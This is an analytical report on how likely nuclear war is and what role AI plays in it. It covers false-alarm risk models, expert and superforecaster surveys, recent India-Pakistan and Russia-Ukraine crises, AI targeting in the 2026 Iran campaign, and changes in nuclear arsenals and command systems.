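| Assumption | Median yearly chance of mistaken launch | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02–7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001–5% |

Based on the means, crises account for about half the risk in the first row. They take up only 0.16 percent of the time, so an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. Leaders' greater willingness to fire in a crisis explains little of that gap, since the averages are one in two in a crisis and one in three in calm. Much of the gap arises because, in a crisis, an unexplained alarm from a single sensor counts as a serious warning, and there were about 140 single-sensor alarms a year. In this model, then, tension raises the risk mainly through warning procedures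 that officials wrote in advance.

If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent in the first row and from 0.3 to 0.03 percent in the second. The second row includes only crisis risk, so this change in deployment would remove 90 percent of that risk even if crises were just as frequent. Keeping both countries' forces at lower alert half the time would roughly halve the risk.

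Fewer false alarms lower the estimated risk less than the simple formula suggests, because Barrett and colleagues estimate how often staff fail to catch a serious alarm from the number staff have caught so far. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that staff would catch the next one. This effect reflects uncertainty about the system and is not a reason to want more alarms.

The model's inputs are outdated. NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s, and Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Russian systems behaved much like American ones. They wrote when neither country was actively threatening the other, so their estimate of how often crises occur looks low after the events since 2022. They also took the chance of a crisis as given, so if AI made crises more common, their model could include the increase but not show that AI had caused it.

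### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people for their own probabilities. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The study, by the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, asked how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045, defining one as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

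The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Spread evenly over 21 years, those estimates are about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent, a wide disagreement that the median doesn't show.

Respondents thought Russia and NATO were the rivals most likely to cause a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. They also said how their forecasts would change if fighting between particular states killed more than 500 people in a year, or if China invaded Taiwan. The table gives the median answers, with experts first and superforecasters second.

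| Event before 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and the United States fight | 5% / 1.8% | 3.1 / 2.8 |
| Russia and another NATO member fight | 10% / 5.5% | 3 / 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% / 19% | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| China and the United States fight | 10% / 6% | 1.8 / 2 |
| North Korea and the United States fight | 4% / 2% | 1.7 / 2 |
| North and South Korea fight | 8% / 3.3% | 1.6 / 1.4 |
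| India and Pakistan fight | 20% / 6.5% | 1.4 / 1 |

The forecasters' threefold increase applies to the whole period to 2045, while the several-hundredfold increase in a crisis compares an hour of crisis with an hour of calm. With the invented figures used earlier, one extra month of crisis would raise the risk of a mistaken launch over 21 years by only about a fifth, even though each day of that month was 1,000 times as dangerous as a calm one. Tripling the risk for two decades is a very large effect by comparison. Some of it may not be causal, however, because forecasters would also take a war as evidence that relations were worse than they had thought.

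The survey can also be used to check the false-alarm model, because it used a definition from Barrett and colleagues. Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2030, a state would fire nuclear weapons because it mistakenly believed it was under attack. The median estimate was 1.3 percent among experts and 0.1 percent among superforecasters, or roughly 0.2 and 0.02 percent a year. Both annual figures are well below Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.9 percent, even though the survey covered every nuclear state.

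The median expert thought mistaken and deliberate use about equally likely (1.3 and 1 percent), while the median superforecaster thought deliberate use five times as likely as mistaken use (0.5 against 0.1 percent). If the superforecasters are right, better warning systems can remove only a small part of the risk.

### Did the forecasters worry about AI?

Respondents with high forecasts pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, weaker arms control, disinformation and "new military technologies". The study's main summary of their reasons does not single out AI. Respondents with low forecasts stressed deterrence, rational leaders, better safety mechanisms and the absence of nuclear use since 1945.

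The median respondent would not change the forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, which counts against the common fear that AI will raise the risk of nuclear use by exposing them. Vaddi could still be right that the United States would change its deployments in response, if the new deployments were no more dangerous than the old ones.

One of the six general policies that the study asked about concerned AI. Under it, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would develop a shared way to assess the risks of AI in NC3 and agree to a moratorium on high-risk uses. The table again lists the experts' medians first, then the superforecasters'.

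| Policy | Reduction in risk of catastrophe | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear states | 25% / 15% | 15% / 10% |
| "Failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear state looks for ways it could use nuclear weapons by accident or mistake | 20% / 10% | 15% / 7% |
| AI risk assessment and moratorium | 20% / 7% | 20% / 9% |
| All nuclear states ratify the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% / 5% | 6.5% / 5% |
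| The US president loses sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% / 3% | 10% / 4% |
| Treaty ending production of material for nuclear weapons | 9% / 3% | 5% / 5% |
| All six together | 50% / 42% | not asked |

Smaller groups of experts considered policies for particular rivals. The median expert thought a US-Russian successor to the New START arms treaty would cut the risk by 20 percent, and regular high-level nuclear talks between the United States and China would cut it by 25 percent. Only 10 experts answered the questions on China.

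The study told respondents to count only the effects that a policy would cause. Given the 20 percent for the AI policy, the median expert apparently expects risky AI in nuclear command to account for a meaningful share of the danger by 2045. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI hardly matters, but I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

Respondents were given a list of plausible policies and expected nearly all of them to help somewhat. The estimate also concerns the next two decades, so it provides little evidence about what AI has already done. Superforecasters put the benefit at only 7 percent.

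A later article version of the study, outlined in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, has the same median forecasts, so it should not count as independent confirmation. It again puts crisis communication first and describes a no-first-use policy and an end to the president's sole authority as relatively less important.

### Disagreement about a single crisis

Much of the disagreement in such surveys might come from different views about how often crises will happen. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, removed that source of disagreement by asking participants to assume a crisis had already begun. For this Carnegie Endowment pilot study, they held three workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China, with 36 participants in all. Participants in each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, each of which had already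 killed 25 people.

Participants estimated the chance of escalation through five further steps: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also assign a probability to skipping steps. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gave the chance of reaching the final step.

For one crisis with China, participants' highest and lowest estimates of the chance of an attack on a US state were twenty orders of magnitude apart. To illustrate the gap, Kwong and colleagues imagine the crisis happening once a second. One participant's figures imply an all-out nuclear war after about 11 seconds, while another's imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Because the estimates varied so widely, the researchers could not tell whether crises with North Korea, Russia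 or China were the most dangerous.

Some of this variation comes from multiplying small numbers. Someone who puts each of five steps at 10 percent gets a final chance of 1 in 100,000, while someone who says 1 percent gets 1 in 10 billion. But participants also disagreed about how an all-out war would come about. On average, each attributed 70 to 75 percent of the chance of such a war to a single route, yet for every crisis the participants between them named at least five different routes as the most likely.

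They agreed more about nuclear alerts. Their estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance that the alert would come before another 100 people had died. Kwong and colleagues therefore see preventing early alerts as a neglected way to reduce risk. It would also make false alarms less dangerous, because fewer forces would be ready to fire when one occurred.

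### What these forecasts cannot show

Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting fairly common events, mostly on questions that resolved within six months. No comparable record exists for nuclear war. Williams and colleagues included some questions that resolve in 2026, such as the number of nuclear warheads in the world, but forecasting that number well does not show that someone can judge whether a leader will use the weapons.

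The outcome by 2045 will probably not settle whether 5 percent or 1 percent was the better forecast. If no catastrophe happens, the experts will have given that outcome a 95 percent chance and the superforecasters 99 percent, so someone who began by trusting the two forecasts equally should then favour the superforecasters by only 51 to 49.

As a substitute, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the median expert's answer. The third of experts who did this worst had a median forecast of 25 percent for a catastrophe, compared with 2 percent for the third who did it best. This suggests that many of the most worried experts misjudge what their colleagues think, but not necessarily the risk of nuclear war, since their colleagues could be wrong.

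Very few of the survey's participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, and most of the experts worked in universities or think tanks, so the survey provides little evidence of how the officials who would handle a crisis see the danger. The survey also had no question about the probability of catastrophe with and without AI.

Governments' own forecasts have the same problem. In autumn 2022, US intelligence estimated a 50 percent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson, according to the journalist Bob Woodward (cited by Kwong and colleagues). Russia withdrew those troops in November, so nobody found out whether the estimate was right.

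## What escalated and what calmed recent nuclear crises?

The scare over Kherson is one of four recent episodes that might have escalated much further. The others are the missile India accidentally fired into Pakistan in March 2022, the fighting between the two countries in May 2025, and the American air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the last case shows how armed forces use AI in war, not how AI affects a crisis between nuclear powers.

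| Episode | Dispute | What raised the danger | What lowered it | AI and other new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, autumn 2022 | Russia's attempt to control Ukraine | Russian defeats and nuclear threats | Russia's retreat from Kherson, American warnings, Chinese and Indian pressure | Public satellite images |
| Missile accident, March 2022 | No active dispute, only the old rivalry | An unexplained missile and two days of Indian silence | Calm relations, an unarmed missile | A fast cruise missile, no known AI |
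| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | A massacre of tourists in Kashmir | Strikes deep inside Pakistan, one of them close to its nuclear planners | Limited targets, American phone calls, a military hotline | Drones, cruise missiles, faked videos |
| Iran, 2026 | A long conflict, partly over Iran's nuclear programme | The scale and speed of the bombing | Iran had no nuclear weapons to use | AI for intelligence, targeting and planning |

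### Russian threats over Ukraine

By autumn 2022 Ukraine had retaken most of the Kharkiv region, and Kherson was next. Russian officials then claimed that Ukraine was developing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material. *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* (Andreikovets) relays a CNN report that American officials had intelligence supporting their fear that the claim was a cover for a Russian nuclear strike.

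They also doubted they would see a strike coming. Tactical nuclear weapons are small enough to move quietly, and Russia could have fired them from launchers already on the battlefield, according to Egypt Independent's version of the CNN report.

The United States responded mainly through diplomacy. In October the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart that the United States knew Russia was considering tactical nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, spoke privately with two of Putin's senior advisers over several months. Arms Control Association's *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* reports that the CIA's director, William Burns, met the head of Russian foreign intelligence in Ankara on 14 November. The United States also enlisted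 China and India to discourage a strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *US “rigorously” prepared for Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine in late 2022*.

It is hard to tell how much this diplomacy achieved. The October warnings could explain why Russia accepted the loss of Kherson without using nuclear weapons, but the Ankara meeting cannot, because Ukrainian troops had entered the city three days earlier, on 11 November. Most of the evidence comes from American officials, who have a reason to credit their own efforts, and Putin may never have been close to ordering a strike. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon and allied intelligence agencies repeatedly found no sign of imminent use. Burns nevertheless said in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk" (reported by NZ Herald). These accounts can both be true, because a leader can consider a strike before anyone prepares one.

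Either way, Russia gave up what it had wanted to keep, which is one of the options Kroenig says a frightened state always has.

The new technology in the public record of this crisis is publicly available satellite imagery, both commercial and government. Withorne used it in *Using emerging technology for escalation management* to count the missile submarines in port at Gadzhiyevo, a base of Russia's Northern Fleet. Five of the seven were there the day before the invasion, and probably two three days later. On 24 October, during the scare, she counted one or two. In March 2023, when Russian threats picked up again, three or four were in port, which is normal. She argues that the public can use such images to tell serious threats from empty ones.

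The method is promising but poorly suited to this crisis. Washington feared the use of a small nuclear weapon launched from in or near Ukraine, whereas the submarines carry long-range missiles. Russia also held a strategic nuclear exercise that October, which would have emptied the port whether or not Putin meant his threats. Anyone who interpreted the October image without accounting for the exercise would have become more worried.

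In March 2022, 13 experienced users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia that year at a median of 0.35 percent (*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, 2022). They thought the most likely cause was an accident or a false alarm. In the autumn, Washington was worried instead about deliberate escalation by a leader who was losing. But a serious accident between two other nuclear powers had happened only two weeks before the forecast.

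### An accidental missile in a calm period

On 9 March 2022 a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, launched from an Indian air base near Sirsa. It flew for about seven minutes and ended up against the boundary wall of a small house in Pakistan's Punjab province, according to The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’*. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The missile apparently has no self-destruct mechanism, so India could not have stopped it after launch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*.

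India's explanation changed. The government first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the air force blamed human error and dismissed three officers (Kadidal, 2022). In a later court filing, it said that the missile's combat connectors had stayed plugged into a junction box, and that the convoy commander had failed to have them disconnected before the launcher moved (Samaa TV). This account is still incomplete, because Indian defence sources had said that a launch would also require someone to bypass the safety locks and enter launch codes (Federation of American Scientists).

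Nothing in the published findings involves AI. India also handled the aftermath poorly, taking two days to admit publicly that it had fired the missile. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, says India did not use the military hotline to tell Pakistan, and that this broke a 1991 agreement on reporting airspace violations. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) notes that Pakistan did not fire back, and both governments projected calm, according to CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University.

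Pakistan's restraint after the accident fits the idea that people are less likely to believe an alarm when relations are calm, though this is only a rough test. A ceasefire had held for a year along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, so Pakistan had little reason to expect an attack. It also would have made no sense to begin one with a single missile that carried no warhead. Petrov reasoned in much the same way about the five missiles in his warning.

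However, the missile also hit no military target and did little damage, which might have been enough to prevent retaliation even if relations had been bad. Pakistan's leaders also didn't have to decide anything while the missile was in flight, because they could wait and examine the wreckage. A lawyer for the Indian government later told the Delhi High Court that the misfire could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He was defending the government's dismissal of one of the officers, so he had a reason to stress how serious the mistake was.

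### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a "false flag operation". India suspended a treaty on sharing river water, and on 7 May it struck nine sites that it described as terrorist camps. The two countries fought until 10 May. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

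For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from India and Pakistan. She concludes that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Each government thought that it could control the fighting and that neither side had much reason to use nuclear weapons first, so larger conventional attacks seemed an acceptable risk. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, in which rivals feel freer to fight below the nuclear level when they feel more secure against nuclear war. Most Pakistani experts reject this account of their region. They say that Pakistan's nuclear policy, which aims to deter large conventional attacks, worked.

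The disagreement matters because both governments believe they managed the crisis well. India thinks it proved it can strike Pakistan without causing a nuclear war, and Pakistan thinks it proved it can retaliate. One of McClafferty's interviewees expected the next confrontation to begin at the level where this one stopped.

The crisis between India and Pakistan escalated to a high level. For the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, and both sides attacked each other with drones.

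Drones made it harder for India and Pakistan to agree on which attacks were retaliation. On the night of 7 May, Pakistan appears to have sent drones and missiles against targets in northern and western India, but its military spokesmen denied it. The next morning India attacked Pakistani air-defence sites and called this a response of "the same intensity". People in Pakistan who believed the military's denial saw a second unprovoked attack. A government can deny a drone raid more easily than a raid by crewed aircraft, because a drone has no pilot to capture. But drones and long-range missiles may also have helped to limit the fighting, since there is no evidence that either side's crewed aircraft entered the other's airspace. In Talmadge's terms, the drones were an intervening variable, affecting how each side read the other's moves after political leaders had decided to fight.

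The most dangerous act came early on 10 May, when India struck at least 11 sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad. The base is just over a mile from the military body that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not been aiming at nuclear facilities, though one described the location as "in a sense a message". Pakistan could have seen the strike on the base as preparation for an attack on its nuclear command. About five hours after the strikes, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister denied this three hours later.

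Accounts differ on how close this came to nuclear use. The Stimson Center judges that India was still several steps short of attacking nuclear targets and that there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises. It finds too little evidence to tell whether Pakistan understood the strike as India meant it, but cites an Indian press report of intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared further attacks aimed at its command systems.

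AI's most visible role in the crisis was in producing fake media. McClafferty describes fabricated video and audio of Indian officials apologising to Pakistan and of Pakistani leaders conceding defeat. She says disinformation could accelerate escalation, but there is no public evidence that any leader ordered an attack because of a fake. The most alarming false story, that India had hit a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, spread on social media and did not depend on AI. At least one of the videos shared with it was an old clip from another conflict. India's air force denied the strike. Pakistani leaders could also check the site themselves, so the rumour was more likely to inflame the public than to deceive the government.

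### How the fighting stopped

The United States was hesitant at first. On 8 May the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, phoned Pakistan's prime minister and India's foreign minister to urge them to de-escalate, according to McClafferty. The same day Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". On 9 May Vance phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation.

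According to CNN, "alarming intelligence" had changed the American view, but nobody has publicly explained what that intelligence was. Vance made the call before the heavy strikes of that night, so they cannot have been the cause. The Wall Street Journal later reported that American intelligence suggested India had fired a BrahMos missile at Pakistan. This explanation is incomplete at best, because debris found in Pakistan indicates that India had already used the BrahMos on 7 May. The Stimson Center suggests that Washington may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces.

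Over the following hours Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, who apparently agreed to pursue a ceasefire. Rubio told India's foreign minister, who reportedly insisted that Pakistan make the offer through the hotline between the two countries' directors of military operations. According to Indian officials, Pakistan's director called at 9:15 a.m. Indian time, but his counterpart did not take the call. They spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30 p.m.

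Rubio could carry an offer that neither government wanted to be seen making first. The hotline let India present the ceasefire as something it had settled directly with Pakistan, and India still denies that the United States mediated. The Stimson Center thinks the American role was major, especially at the end, and more effective than anyone else's. Officials from Iran and Saudi Arabia also visited both capitals, but it isn't clear what they achieved.

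Both sides also wanted to stop. Pakistan seems to have agreed to pursue a ceasefire before it could have known how much damage its missiles had done, so it cannot have based that decision on a careful count of gains and losses. India could have continued but chose not to. The hotline worked because both governments were by then willing to use it. India had not used the existing hotline in March 2022, even though it had an urgent reason to call.

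### The same accident in May 2025

McClafferty thinks an accident like the one in 2022 could have looked deliberate in May 2025 and led to immediate retaliation. Anything more precise is inference, but three differences seem important.

India was already firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistan, so a stray one would have looked exactly like a deliberate attack. An Indian explanation would have been much less believable, and if it had again taken two days, half the conflict would have passed before it arrived. Pakistan also had missiles ready to fire, which would have made a quick response easier. It would probably have responded with conventional weapons, as it did to the deliberate attacks. Nuclear use would have been much more likely if the stray missile had landed on or near Pakistan's nuclear command.

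A single unarmed missile fired by accident might have attracted little attention on the night of 9 May, when India was attacking 11 sites. The worst time for an accident may have been the two weeks before 7 May, when Pakistan was expecting an attack, or the first hours of the ceasefire. One missile could then have started or restarted the fighting. If this is right, the danger from an accident depends on what each side expects as well as on how much violence is already under way.

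### AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran and more than 2,000 in about a week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Their main AI system was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. In 2024, the American command for the Middle East was already feeding it data from 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

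*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the military relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Maven contains Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

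Military officials describe a more modest role. A spokesman said that AI first screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on checking it (Jewish World Review). Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that people always made the final decision to shoot, while AI reduced work that had taken hours or days to seconds (DefenseScoop). A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not show how long anyone spent checking each one, because planners had probably prepared many of them beforehand.

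On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report that American investigators had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish whether AI had any part in choosing the target.

The campaign also complicates the argument that leaders control which technologies they use. Hours before the strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. The military used it anyway, because removing it from the Pentagon's systems would have taken months, according to Olson.

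None of these reports describes AI in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026) say that at the Pentagon, nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and other work.

The pace of the campaign matters most for nuclear crises. In May 2025 the main rounds of attacks were hours apart, which gave American officials time to telephone both sides. A nuclear-armed country hit by a thousand strikes in a day would have much less time to talk, and it might reasonably fear that its nuclear weapons were next. However, Cooper compared the campaign with the American assault on Iraq in 2003, which was a little over half the scale and came long before Maven existed, so speed on this scale does not come from AI alone. An attacker that feared nuclear retaliation might also choose to go slowly, as India did.

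### What the episodes support

Political aims and direct contacts explain most of what the public knows about the crises between nuclear powers. Russia made threats while it was losing territory. India wanted to punish Pakistan for an attack it blamed on Pakistan, and Pakistan wanted to show that it could hit back. Both stopped when more fighting seemed likely to do them more harm than good. AI made false videos easier to produce, but no known decision depended on them.

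This supports the view that politics matters most, but it is much weaker evidence that AI has had little effect. Two of the episodes took place in 2022, when Maven already existed but did not yet include a language model such as Claude. They show that a serious scare can happen without the newest AI tools, but not how those tools would affect one now. Only the 2025 fighting involved two nuclear powers at a time when such tools were becoming common.

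The cases are also a poor sample. They are well known because something alarming happened and then stopped, and none ended in nuclear use. We therefore cannot check whether a crisis that ended in nuclear war would also have had phone calls and limited targets.

Secrecy also makes AI's role hard to judge, because American intelligence agencies have not said how they obtained or analysed the information that worried Washington in 2022 and 2025. If AI found an early sign of danger on 9 May 2025, it may have helped to calm the crisis by prompting Vance's call. But Vance might have made the same call if AI had exaggerated the danger, and the public account would not show the difference.

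The more likely an effect of AI was to become public, the more the lack of evidence counts against it. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone starts with a 50 percent estimate that AI affected an intelligence assessment in one of these crises. If such an effect had only a 20 percent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of evidence should lower the estimate to about 44 percent. A dramatic effect, such as a leader following an AI system's recommendation to attack, would be harder to hide. If it had an 80 percent chance of becoming public, the lack of evidence would lower a 50 percent estimate to about 17 percent.

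## What has changed in nuclear forces and command systems since the early 2010s?

The second claim in the sceptical view is that nuclear command and control has changed little since the early 2010s. This is easier to check than most claims about AI in a crisis, because outsiders can count missile silos but cannot see what software contributed to an intelligence warning. The claim concerns only NC3, but people often extend it to nuclear weapons and nuclear danger in general, which have changed far more.

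### What has stayed the same

As in 2010, a US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's consent, and crews can launch silo-based missiles before incoming warheads land. Leaders have no more time to decide than they had then, because missile speed and geography still set the limit.

American plans still allow the president either to launch on warning of an attack or to wait. In *On the Precipice*, a study of the American command system for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) writes that the government avoids saying which it would prefer because it thinks an uncertain enemy is easier to deter.

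The United States still relies on Minuteman III missiles, which entered service in 1970. It had 450 in 2010 and has 400 now. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Minuteman's replacement, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost estimate. The Air Force therefore expects to keep Minuteman until at least 2050, rather than retiring it in the mid-2030s as planned.

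The best-known piece of old equipment in nuclear command systems is the floppy disk. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that a system for sending messages to nuclear forces ran on 1970s IBM computers and eight-inch disks. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in 2019 but kept the old computers at the time. The new storage did not affect who could give an order or how long they had to decide.

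### A command system halfway through replacement

The United States is now replacing much larger parts of its NC3. The table draws on Hays's account.

| Task | Older equipment | Replacement or upgrade | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending orders by protected satellite link | Milstar and AEHF satellites | Evolved Strategic Satcom | $2.8 billion contract in July 2025 for the first two satellites; service planned by the 2030s |
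| Detecting missile launches from space | A few large infrared satellites | New large satellites, plus many smaller ones in other orbits | Under way |
| Tracking warheads by radar | Sites built between the late 1950s and the 1980s | Digital upgrades, mostly at the same sites | Carried out in phases |
| Commanding from the air | E-4B, a converted Boeing 747-200 | Survivable Airborne Operations Center | $13 billion contract in 2024 |
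| Detecting nuclear explosions | Sensors carried mainly on GPS satellites | Upgraded sensors | Behind the other programmes |

Much of the new equipment is not yet in service, so the sceptical claim describes the present American system better than the one the Pentagon is building. Money is only part of the difficulty. The Pentagon put the head of STRATCOM in charge of the whole NC3 effort in 2018, but Hays thinks too many other organisations still share responsibility for it.

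New equipment can also affect a decision without any change to the launch rules. The large infrared satellites have passed a certification process meant to show that they will work as intended in a nuclear crisis. Many of the smaller satellites have not, though they may also provide warning data. If three uncertified satellites indicated a launch and the certified one did not, staff would have to decide how much weight to give the lower-quality data. Hays raises this question, and he thinks officials are deploying the satellites faster than they are answering it.

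Replacing analogue parts with digital ones also has mixed effects. Old equipment gives hackers fewer ways in, but it is slow and hard to maintain. The places where old and new parts meet may be particularly vulnerable to malicious software or false data. Kristensen and Korda say that AI now contributes to many states' command systems, and that analysts assume it is used mainly for supporting tasks.

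### Fewer warheads, but more growing arsenals

Kristensen and Korda's study is a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The table shows their figures beside SIPRI's estimates for January 2013. All the figures are approximate, and SIPRI has since revised its methods.

| | January 2013 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 8,500 | 5,420 |
| United States | 7,700 | 5,042 |
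| China | 250 | 620 |
| France | 300 | 370, including up to 80 retired |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 90–110 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 100–120 | 170 |
| Israel | 80 | 90 |
| North Korea | Fewer than 10 | 60 |
| World total | 17,270 | 12,187 |
| Deployed with missiles or at bases | 4,400 | 4,012 |
| On high alert | Nearly 2,000 | 2,100–2,200 |

The world total of nuclear warheads fell by almost 30 percent because Russia and the United States dismantled old ones. The other seven countries' arsenals grew by about half, excluding retired French weapons. The number of warheads on high alert, which matters most for the risk of a mistaken launch, hardly changed.

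Kristensen and Korda expect that countries will soon build new warheads faster than they dismantle old ones. They estimate that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 during 2025, but much of that increase came from new information about Russian weapons that may have existed already. Estimates will probably become less accurate because the New START treaty, which gave the public official data on American and Russian deployments, expired in February 2026.

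China accounts for the largest increase. In 2022 the Pentagon projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035 if it kept up its pace, but the pace has since slowed. The Pentagon's latest report describes a drop from an estimated 100 new warheads a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and SIPRI's estimate of China's total rose by only about 20 during 2025, to 620. China would have to add 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, or 88 a year to reach 1,500 by the end of 2035. At 20 a year, it would have about 820 by the end of 2035.

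The Pentagon nevertheless says China remains on track for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, asks how slower production can lead to a "massive nuclear expansion" and notes that the Pentagon's report gave no estimate for 2025, the first such omission in many years. One possible answer is that China is building launchers first. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of either country's usable stockpile, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

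### A third country prepares to launch on warning

How China stores its warheads may matter more than how many it has. For decades it kept them apart from its missiles. If Beijing had received a false alarm in 2010, a launch within minutes would have been very unlikely, because crews would first have had to collect the warheads and fit them to the missiles.

That safeguard is weakening. The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, very likely so that it can respond quickly to warning of an attack (Breaking Defense, *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable*, 2025). Erickson (2025) lists rapid launches in December 2024 among the Pentagon report's most important disclosures. Some Chinese mobile units may now fit warheads to their missiles during peacetime exercises, and US officials have privately said that a submarine on patrol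 may carry warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has deployed up to 34 warheads in this way. They think India may also have begun occasionally sending about 12 warheads to sea on a single submarine.

Nearly all the evidence about China comes from the American government, which has reasons to stress the threat. Nobody has shown publicly that the silo missiles carry nuclear warheads. In November 2025, China repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning of a real attack would be consistent with that promise, but launching after a false alarm would make China the first to use nuclear weapons, even though it believed it was retaliating.

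China appears to be copying the American and Russian practice of checking satellite warnings against radar, which should catch many errors. But warning systems tend to have faults when they are new. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, doubted a missile alarm in 1983 partly because he knew the Soviet warning satellites were new, and a Chinese officer might not have the same doubts. A third country that launches on warning also adds its own false alarms to those of the United States and Russia.

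But if Chinese leaders believe their silo missiles could escape a first strike, they have less reason to use them early in a conventional war. Whether this benefit outweighs the added danger of a mistake depends on how well the warning system works, and outsiders know very little about that.

### Russia's new weapons

Russia has spent much of the period replacing Soviet weapons, with uneven results. The Sarmat, a large intercontinental missile, is more than eight years late and has failed most of its tests. In October 2025 Russia claimed that its nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. It also claimed to have tested Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, and the next month it launched a submarine designed to carry the torpedo.

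These two weapons would do little to shorten a president's decision time. Burevestnik's claimed flight implies an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner. A slow weapon that can go around missile defences is more useful for retaliation than for a surprise attack on silos.

The Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile, worries me more than either. It can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and a country under attack could not tell which until they landed. Russia fired the conventional version at Ukraine in November 2024 and showed the missile operating in Belarus in December 2025. A treaty between Washington and Moscow banned land-based missiles of this range until it lapsed in 2019.

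China, India, Pakistan and North Korea also have missiles with both nuclear and conventional roles, and Kristensen and Korda believe that all five countries are improving them. These missiles add to the number of entangled targets in a conventional war.

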